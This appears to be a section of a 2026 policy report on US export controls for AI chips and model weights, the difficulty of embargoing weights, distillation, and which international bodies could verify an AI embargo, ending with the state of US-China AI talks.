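Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of tracking. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. Commerce could choose location signals or only periodic inspections. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" does not mean random, so owners might have time to prepare. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the allegations about replica servers support the point. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

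The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet held the final votes on this one.

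Chipmakers have mainly argued that tracking might not work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. But Nvidia has decided to require foreign customers to use its own tracking software, which makes the objection hard to maintain, at least for chips in connected data centres.

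Nvidia also argued in October that the chip diversion authorities and journalists had found was insignificant compared with the computing power China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). But by Epoch AI's figures, the alleged cases alone equal about a quarter of the computing power that China imported legally or produced itself. Nvidia could be right only if much of the alleged diversion did not happen or the chips never reached China.

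Even a perfect location check would not stop a smuggled chip from working. Once the chip is in China, the United States can stop selling to whoever diverted it, but can't easily get it back. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before operating.

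## Why model weights are harder to embargo

Someone who smuggles chips into China has to move heavy servers with serial numbers and shipping papers. The AI models that run on those chips are much easier to move, because a trained model is a computer file.

### What the file contains

An AI model consists of a design, which sets out a long series of calculations, and the weights, which are numbers that determine how much each calculation counts. Training adjusts the weights until the model's output becomes useful, which for the largest models takes thousands of chips and several months. The design is often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), so the weights are the part worth stealing. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model without paying for the training.

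The size of the file depends on how many numbers, or parameters, the model has and how precisely the file stores each one. Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about a trillion parameters, according to Epoch AI. At one byte each, they would take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

BIS wrote that a thief could send stolen weights anywhere in the world instantaneously. This slightly exaggerates the speed, since sending one terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours. The owner may never notice the theft, because copying the file leaves the original in place.

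### Why the usual methods fail

If smugglers take 50 of a data centre's 1,000 chips, an inspector can discover the loss by counting the remaining 950, but copying a weights file leaves the original in place, so a count shows nothing missing. Inspectors also can't use a count to set an upper limit on how many copies the target has, because it can make thousands more from one.

Mirror statistics fail because neither country's customs officers record a download. Interdiction fails because the file travels through the same cables as other internet traffic, and the sender can encrypt it, split it and use several routes. The Beira patrol, by contrast, could wait for tankers off a single port. The best chance to stop a weights file is on the developer's own network, where a large outgoing transfer may look unusual.

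Recalling model weights also fails, because an owner who hands over or deletes a file may have kept another copy, and no inspection can rule that out. An owner who sends a chip to an embassy no longer has it. BIS argued that even one diversion of weights could be extremely dangerous, because a terrorist group that obtained them might keep the model's full capabilities permanently.

Embargoes on ammunition can create shortages because fighters use it up, but running a model does not use up its weights. The closest precedent in the South African case is Gerald Bull's artillery designs, which the country kept using after an American court had jailed him. Weights are easier to use than a gun design, which is worthless without a factory. But weights go out of date, so a government that relied on theft to keep up with the best models would have to steal repeatedly.

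### Classification 4E091

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS created the first American export control on model weights, entry 4E091 on its list of controlled items. The entry covered "closed" models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. That is about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days, if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. BIS did not think any existing model had reached this level, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025).

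Exporters would have needed a licence for every country, and BIS would normally have refused it for all but 18 allies. Companies based in the United States or those allied countries could have received the weights without a licence, even at sites elsewhere, if they met security conditions, but they could not have kept them in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The control would also have applied to weights produced abroad on chips subject to American rules. Foreign customers could still have used a model over the internet, because they would have received its answers and not the weights.

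BIS used the number of training operations as a proxy for capability, and acknowledged that better measures might become available. Later estimates by Epoch AI suggest that the proxy was rough:

- OpenAI's GPT-5, its flagship in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the control would have missed it.
- xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, five times the threshold.
- Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴. It scored about the same as Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities with roughly one-86th of the computing.

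Epoch AI calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but a tenfold error would not eliminate the difference between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5.

The control exempted "open" weights, which a developer publishes for anyone to download. The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones and that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks for now. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, because nobody would have a reason to steal them. Each stronger open release could therefore have exempted more closed models.

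Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole rule, including its worldwide limits on chip exports, saying it would stifle innovation and damage diplomatic relations (Mondaq, *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, 2025). The head of BIS told his enforcement officials not to apply the rule in the meantime (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). The rule of November 2026 removed 4E091. BIS never enforced the control, so there is no record of how well it would have worked.

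The November rule can still affect the supply of models indirectly. Holland & Knight point out that its limit on remote computing also applies to non-Chinese data centre customers that train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. But the licence requirement applies to the data centre's chips, not the weights.

### Watching custody instead of movement

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* contrasts computing hardware, which monitors can detect, count and restrict, with data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. Weights are just as easy to copy, but only a few companies hold those of the most capable closed models, so monitors could watch the places where these companies store the files.

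*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. The aim was to let governments check how a model is used, which they can do only if they know about every running copy. The same arrangement would help enforce an embargo, because inspectors could check how many copies exist, who can open them and how much data can leave the building.

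A limit on outgoing data could considerably slow the theft of model weights. Suppose 100,000 people are using a model at once, and each receives 50 tokens a second. A token is a piece of a word and takes up about four bytes, so the data centre sends out 20 megabytes a second. If the operator caps outgoing traffic at that rate, a thief who took over the entire connection would need 14 hours to copy one terabyte, and every user would notice. A thief who used only 1% of it would need 58 days. The cap would work less well for a model that produces video, which needs a much faster connection, and it would not stop an employee from copying the weights onto a portable drive.

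Inspections can't show whether someone copied the weights before they began, because copying a file leaves a data centre looking the same. Employees may know more, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews, which can cover many kinds of violation, to be effective. The Rhodesia committee's most serious case came from documents shared by a bank employee, who went to prison for sharing them, so employees would need legal protection and a safe way to report.

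Lawful transfers between companies are easier to follow because they leave a record of contracts and payments, but they can still hide diversion. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the 2025 rule included a warning for American cloud companies that train an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and then hand over the weights. The cloud company has sent nothing abroad, but the subsidiary might pass the weights to its parent.

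Public releases are the easiest transfers to detect. A monitor can download the weights on the first day and test what the model can do, but the target of the embargo can download them that day too.

### What the hardware reveals

A stolen model is useless without chips to run it. Each H100 chip has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so the size of the model's file determines how many chips are needed just to hold it. The table below lists that number for three models, calculated from parameter counts in Epoch AI's data. A common form of compression stores each parameter in half a byte instead of two bytes, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

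| Model | Parameters | File at two bytes each | H100s to hold it | File at half a byte each | H100s to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 62 GB | 1 | 16 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 470 GB | 6 | 118 GB | 2 |
| Qwen3-Max | about 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 25 | 500 GB | 7 |

A government that wanted to offer a stolen trillion-parameter model to 10 million people would need far more chips than it would need just to hold the file.

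1. **One working copy.** At one byte per parameter the file needs 13 chips. Servers usually hold eight, so the government uses two servers, or 16 chips, and has some memory left for users' conversations.
2. **Demand.** Each person receives 10,000 tokens a day, including the model's hidden reasoning. That is 100 billion tokens a day, or about 1.2 million a second on average and perhaps 2.3 million at busy times.
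3. **Total.** If each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second, the service needs about 2,300 chips, or roughly 145 working copies.

Actual output per chip could be several times higher or lower, depending on the model and the length of the conversations. A service of this size would still need a substantial data centre, which monitors might find by tracking chip purchases or electricity use.

A weapons laboratory with 100 engineers would be much harder to find. If all of them used the model at once, at 50 tokens a second each, they would need 5,000 tokens a second, and a single 16-chip copy could produce 16,000. With compression, the laboratory would need only one eight-chip server. A compressed 31-billion-parameter model would run on a powerful gaming computer. Hardware checks therefore work well for finding mass use but poorly for the small, secret uses that worry governments most.

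The laboratory could also rent its chips. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November rule as a significant exception to that advice. But 16 H100s are about 2% of the rule's threshold. The customer checks the rule requires may reveal who is renting the chips but don't identify the model running on them.

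### Open weights

Because the target can already download open models, an embargo on closed weights can deny it only the capabilities those models lack. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index was eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other measurements give different lags. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched the open model GLM-5.2 with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests may understate the gap by almost half, although some companies that host open models may run them badly, which would make the models look worse in private tests.

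Supporters of open weights can point to the benefits that the Bureau of Industry and Security listed in 2025. Small research groups can study a model's safety and develop defences against cyberattacks, small companies can build products such as translation tools, and governments can test a model without relying on its developer. Supporters can also argue that an American ban on publishing weights would achieve little, because many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. China, the main target of the chip controls, would still have those models.

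The case against publishing model weights is that it can't be undone. Developers train closed models to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with making a biological weapon, and these safeguards are easier to remove with access to the weights. If someone discovers a dangerous capability a month after release, the developer can correct its own copy but can't recall the others. The small lag between open and closed models also makes BIS's original exemption for open models harder to defend, because it rested partly on their being less powerful.

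How much the lag helps depends on what people can do during it. Six months may be long enough for software companies to find and fix many of their security flaws with a closed model before attackers have an equally capable open one. It is probably too short to develop and distribute new defences against a biological weapon. BIS wanted time to understand each generation of models before the weights spread widely. An embargo on closed weights could provide some of that time, but it could not keep the capability from the target for long unless developers everywhere also stopped publishing comparable models.

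### Training on another model's answers

A company can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. It asks the model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, a technique called distillation. The new model has different weights, so a control on the original file does not apply to it.

Suppose a company collects a million answers of 1,000 tokens each, which costs $10,000 at $10 per million tokens. If the company spreads the questions over 500 accounts for 30 days, each account sends about 67 a day, which could pass for ordinary use. The developer might notice that the accounts share payment details or send similar questions, but an outside inspector who guarded only the weights file would see nothing wrong.

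Distillation copies a model less completely than theft does, and the new model may be weaker on subjects the questions did not cover. The company also needs a reasonably good model to start from and chips to train it, so chip controls can still limit distillation. Developers can limit it too by checking their customers and restricting how much each may use, but these measures inconvenience lawful users, and developers would have to share information to catch a company that collects answers from several developers.

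## Which kind of body could monitor an AI embargo

A national agency enforces the American chip controls, but an embargo enforced by many countries would need a shared monitor. Earlier embargoes and arms treaties offer four models: a Security Council committee with a panel of experts, a coalition team like the MSMT, a suppliers' group like CoCom (the committee through which Western governments coordinated export controls during the Cold War), and a treaty organisation with its own inspectors.

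### The four models

| Model | Who must consent | What information it could demand | What it could do about a violation | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council committee and panel | Nine Council members, with no veto; the target need not agree | Answers from any government, though it can't compel them | Publish findings and put people or companies on a sanctions list | Any permanent member when the Council creates or renews it; any of the 15 members inside the committee |
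| Coalition team | Its own members | None from outsiders; members share what they choose | Publish findings, which members can act on under their own laws | No outsider, but a member can withhold evidence |
| Suppliers' group | The governments of the main suppliers | Whatever members agree to share about sales and licences | Refuse further sales | Any member, if the group decides by consensus |
| Treaty body with inspectors | Every state it is to inspect | Declarations, and access to the sites the treaty covers | Report the violator, suspend its rights or refer it to the Security Council | A state that stays out or leaves; sometimes a majority of the governing board |

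In an invented case, a data centre in Malaysia has 2,000 H100s on its books. An employee reports that only 1,200 are there and that the owner sold the other 800 to a laboratory in a country under embargo.

A UN panel would write to Malaysia, ask to visit, and report to its committee, where any member friendly to the laboratory's government could block a response. A coalition team would check the story against its members' intelligence and publish it. A suppliers' group could stop selling to the owner until he accounted for the chips, which would work if no member kept selling to him. Treaty inspectors could count the chips and establish that 800 were missing, assuming Malaysia had joined the treaty. They could follow the chips to the laboratory only if the laboratory's government had joined too.

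### CoCom and the suppliers of chips

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, began work in Paris around the start of 1950. It grew to include 17 members, which were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Without signing a treaty, they agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet Union, its allies and China, and each government then licensed its own exporters. A government needed the consent of all the others to make an exception for the most sensitive goods. CoCom had a small secretariat and no inspectors.

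This arrangement worked badly when a company lied to its own government. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines for making submarine propellers, using export papers that described simpler equipment. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the controllers. In late 1985 a former employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to CoCom. CoCom passed the matter to Japan, where officials accepted Toshiba Machine's denial, much as governments had accepted traders' certificates in the Rhodesian cases. Japan prosecuted only after the United States pressed it to. In 1988 the US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and a Kongsberg subsidiary for three years, a penalty CoCom could not have imposed.

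CoCom's members shared a target, and most of them relied on the United States for their defence. CoCom closed in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, admitted Russia. Wassenaar also decides by consensus, so a likely target of its controls gains a veto by joining. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to Wassenaar's control lists.

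An informal group modelled on CoCom could monitor an AI chip embargo with only a few members. Taiwan would be essential because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The other essential members would be the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which together supply the chip designs, the chipmaking machines and most of the fast memory. Taiwan could join an informal group, but it could not sit on a Security Council committee because it is not a UN member.

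A suppliers' group for chips can't control chips that the target makes itself. In November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent was defending the administration's policy, and if he is too optimistic, the group would lose its influence sooner than his estimate suggests. A suppliers' group for weights would face a bigger problem, because it would need China, the source of many leading open models, as a member.

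### Inspectors under a treaty

Treaty inspectors can enter places that a panel can't, because governments have agreed in advance to admit them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states, has the strongest inspection powers of this kind. Wasil and colleagues explain that any member can request a "challenge inspection" of another, which can start at 12 hours' notice and which the accused state can't refuse. The organisation's 41-member council can stop the inspection only with 31 votes, so no single country can block it to protect an ally. But no government requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the chemical weapons treaty.

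Inspectors also depend on others to act on what they find. The 35-nation board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can refer a state to the Security Council but can't impose sanctions. If an AI agency worked the same way, a case against China or the United States would go to the Security Council, where the accused state could veto any sanctions.

Governments can also withdraw their consent to inspections. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear forces and required both to agree on how to settle disputes. Russia halted the inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty six months later. The United States at least knew immediately that it could no longer inspect Russia's forces, whereas a government that relies on intelligence may not notice when its sources are being deceived.

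Even an agency with inspectors may need a tip to find a violation. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the IAEA then confirmed it. Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which violated a treaty that had no inspectors.

### Eight conditions

The earlier embargoes suggest eight conditions that make monitoring easier. The table applies them to chips and weights as things stood in December 2026.

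| Condition | Chips | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| A shared legal duty | No. The controls are national laws. | No. BIS has removed the only American control. |
| Few suppliers | Yes. One company makes most of the advanced chips, although many resellers handle them later. | Partly. Few companies hold the best closed models, but many publish open ones that are months behind. |
| Countable goods | Yes. Each chip has its own serial number. | No. Copying a file leaves nothing missing. |
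| A register | Not yet. Nobody has a complete list. | Only for authorised copies. A developer could list its own but not the stolen ones. |
| Access to sites | Partly. BIS can visit where the host government agrees, which excludes most sites that matter in China. | Little. Developers could admit inspectors, but a visit can't rule out earlier copying. |
| Investigators no single state can dismiss | No. BIS officers work for the US government, which can reassign them or change their priorities. | No. No such investigators exist, and governments would hesitate to let foreigners near their best models. |
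| A consequence for violators | Partly. Suppliers can cut off a smuggler, but the smuggled chips keep working. | Weak. Courts can punish a thief they can reach, but nobody can recall the file. |
| Help for transit states | Little. Countries that cooperate may get licences more easily, but nobody pays their costs. | Hardly relevant. A file crosses borders without stopping at customs, so there are few transit costs to repay. |

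Governments could fill most of the gaps for chips if they chose to. The suppliers could create a register without the target's consent by selling only to buyers who report where each chip is. They could also give countries like Malaysia a reason to cooperate. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA and the OPCW attract members by helping them with peaceful nuclear energy and chemistry, and a chip group could promise reliable supplies to countries that admit its auditors.

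No agreement can solve the counting problem for model weights, and monitoring a model would become pointless once someone published its weights.

Of these conditions, having a small number of suppliers who are willing to refuse a sale probably matters more than having a universal legal duty. Rhodesia got its oil despite a universal legal duty to cut it off. The American chip controls rest on no such duty, yet they push Chinese companies towards smugglers and foreign data centres.

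### The veto and the choice of target

The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15%, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the* (2026). Both are permanent members of the Security Council, so either can veto an embargo against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions.

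Only a coalition or a suppliers' group could monitor an embargo on China. It would work outside China's borders and against China's wishes, as the American controls do now. China could also retaliate by withholding goods it supplies, whereas Rhodesia had nothing comparable to withhold except perhaps chrome. China has suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and in November it threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

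If the two countries agree that neither will train a model above a certain size, each has a reason to admit inspectors, because it can inspect the other only if it does. A treaty body or a system of mutual inspections would suit this agreement, and the Council could endorse it afterwards, as it endorsed the 2015 Iran deal. But the inspectors would have to establish what the chips were being used for as well as where they were, which is harder.

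The two sides would also face unequal risks. If inspectors missed 2% of the chips in each country, the missed chips in the United States would make up 1.5% of the world total and those in China 0.3%, based on the UN panel's figures for each country's share. China would probably demand stricter checks in the United States than it accepted at home.

The Council can impose an embargo on a third party, because both countries may want the same thing. It has in effect already imposed a chip embargo on North Korea. Resolution 2397 of December 2017, which China and Russia supported, bans sales to North Korea of everything in the two customs chapters that cover machinery and electrical equipment, including servers and chips. This embargo is legally binding and has a committee to oversee it, but it no longer has any investigators.

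Scher and Thiergart argued in 2024 that the United States might not need an agreement with China if export controls and strong security preserved its lead, since it could then control the most advanced AI through domestic law. That argument is weaker now that open models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

### What recent proposals recommend

Researchers have proposed several ways to verify an AI agreement, most of them meant for a limit that the major powers accept rather than an embargo on one of those powers.

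Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance when either might use its full resources to cheat. They propose tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many sites. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but most of the technical methods need years of research.

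One proposed method limits the speed of the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links and a slow link to the outside. The slow link is fast enough to send text answers to users, but training across many groups requires them to repeatedly exchange updates to the whole model. For a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, one full exchange is two terabytes, which takes 28 hours at 20 megabytes a second. If training needs 10,000 exchanges, communication alone would take almost 32 years. A technique that needed a hundredth as many exchanges, each a hundredth of the size, would cut that to 28 hours, so the limit would have to change as training methods improved.

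*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A cheat would have to defeat every layer that applies to a violation, so the system could still work if one failed. If each of three layers missed a violation half the time and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it one time in eight. According to the paper, some of the technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested.

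The most detailed design for an institution is in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, June 2026). The paper examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. It recommends a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, with a monitoring network inspired by the one run by the body that prepares for the nuclear test ban treaty. That network of 337 facilities operates even though the treaty is not in force and neither the United States nor China has ratified it, so an AI network might also start before an AI treaty takes effect.

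The AI network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and inspectors would visit sites when something looked wrong. Some inspections would start automatically when the data showed an anomaly, because governments rarely accuse a violator that has a powerful ally. For example, a site might declare 1,000 H100s, which need roughly 1.5 megawatts with cooling. If it drew four megawatts for a month, inspectors would go there without waiting for an accusation. They might find that legitimate ordinary servers were using the extra power. Someone would also have to decide how large an anomaly should trigger an inspection, and governments that expected to be inspected would push for a high threshold.

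The Uppsala data give less support for a new organisation than the proposal suggests. Inspectors came from an institution 47% of the time in multilateral treaties and 5% of the time in bilateral ones, where the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. These figures show what negotiators chose but don't measure how well the inspections worked. An agreement between the United States and China alone would be bilateral, so precedent would favour mutual inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect trouble finding staff, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

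Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, leaves open whether AI needs its own IAEA. She asks instead which of 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate countries' nuclear programmes would work for AI. The agency's method is to compare what a state declares, what inspectors find and what other sources report. She discusses three of the tools in detail:

- **A database of public information.** The agency's system collects news, scientific papers and other material twice a day, and analysts correct the automatic labels. She rates an AI version highly feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's permission, much as the Shipping Research Bureau did with tanker records.
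- **Voluntary reports.** AI companies already publish some information about their models and could add more. She rates this as moderately feasible because it depends on their goodwill.
- **Hardware inventories.** Data centres would list all their equipment in confidence. She gives this a low rating because it needs a central authority that can demand the lists.

Krawec's low rating for inventories seems to contradict Scher and Thiergart, who say that physical inspections could begin at once. They differ mostly because Scher and Thiergart assume that governments strongly want an agreement, while Krawec rates what could happen under present conditions. Her assumption fits 2026 better, but the tool she rates most feasible is also the easiest to evade, because a secret project would not be announced.

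The Scientific Advisory Board found that expert estimates of what it would take to build verification into chips ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". It suggests starting with self-reporting and secure records, and raises the possibility of neutral data centres that rival states would build and guard together. Avellar and Grunewald would use American export controls to test methods that a later agreement could adopt. Those tests would reveal practical faults, but they might not show whether the methods work against a government with its own intelligence service, which has far more capacity to cheat than a cloud company that wants more chips from Nvidia.

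### The US–China dialogue so far

China and the United States have started to talk about AI risks, but not about inspecting each other. China's commerce ministry said they had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. The Americans call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI.

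InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House gave no opening date for the US-China channel for AI incidents and did not explain which incidents would count or what each side would share. A likely case is an AI agent that enters computer systems in the other country without permission. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Domestic reporting rules would also help a future monitoring body, because a government can't pass on information that its companies withhold.

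The next exchange was due by November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks included this. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says more generally that AI should always remain under human control. Even a written promise would be hard to verify, since neither side can watch the other's commanders at work. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was open.

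The embargo and the dialogue are proceeding at the same time. The Commerce Department announced its rule on remote computing three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent sees no conflict between competing over AI and agreeing on human control of weapons, and China has objected to the rule but kept talking. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), China also wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI worldwide. That would give China a veto over anything that went through the Security Council.

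Analysts expect little more in the near term. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, calls an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle the future of their tariff truce.
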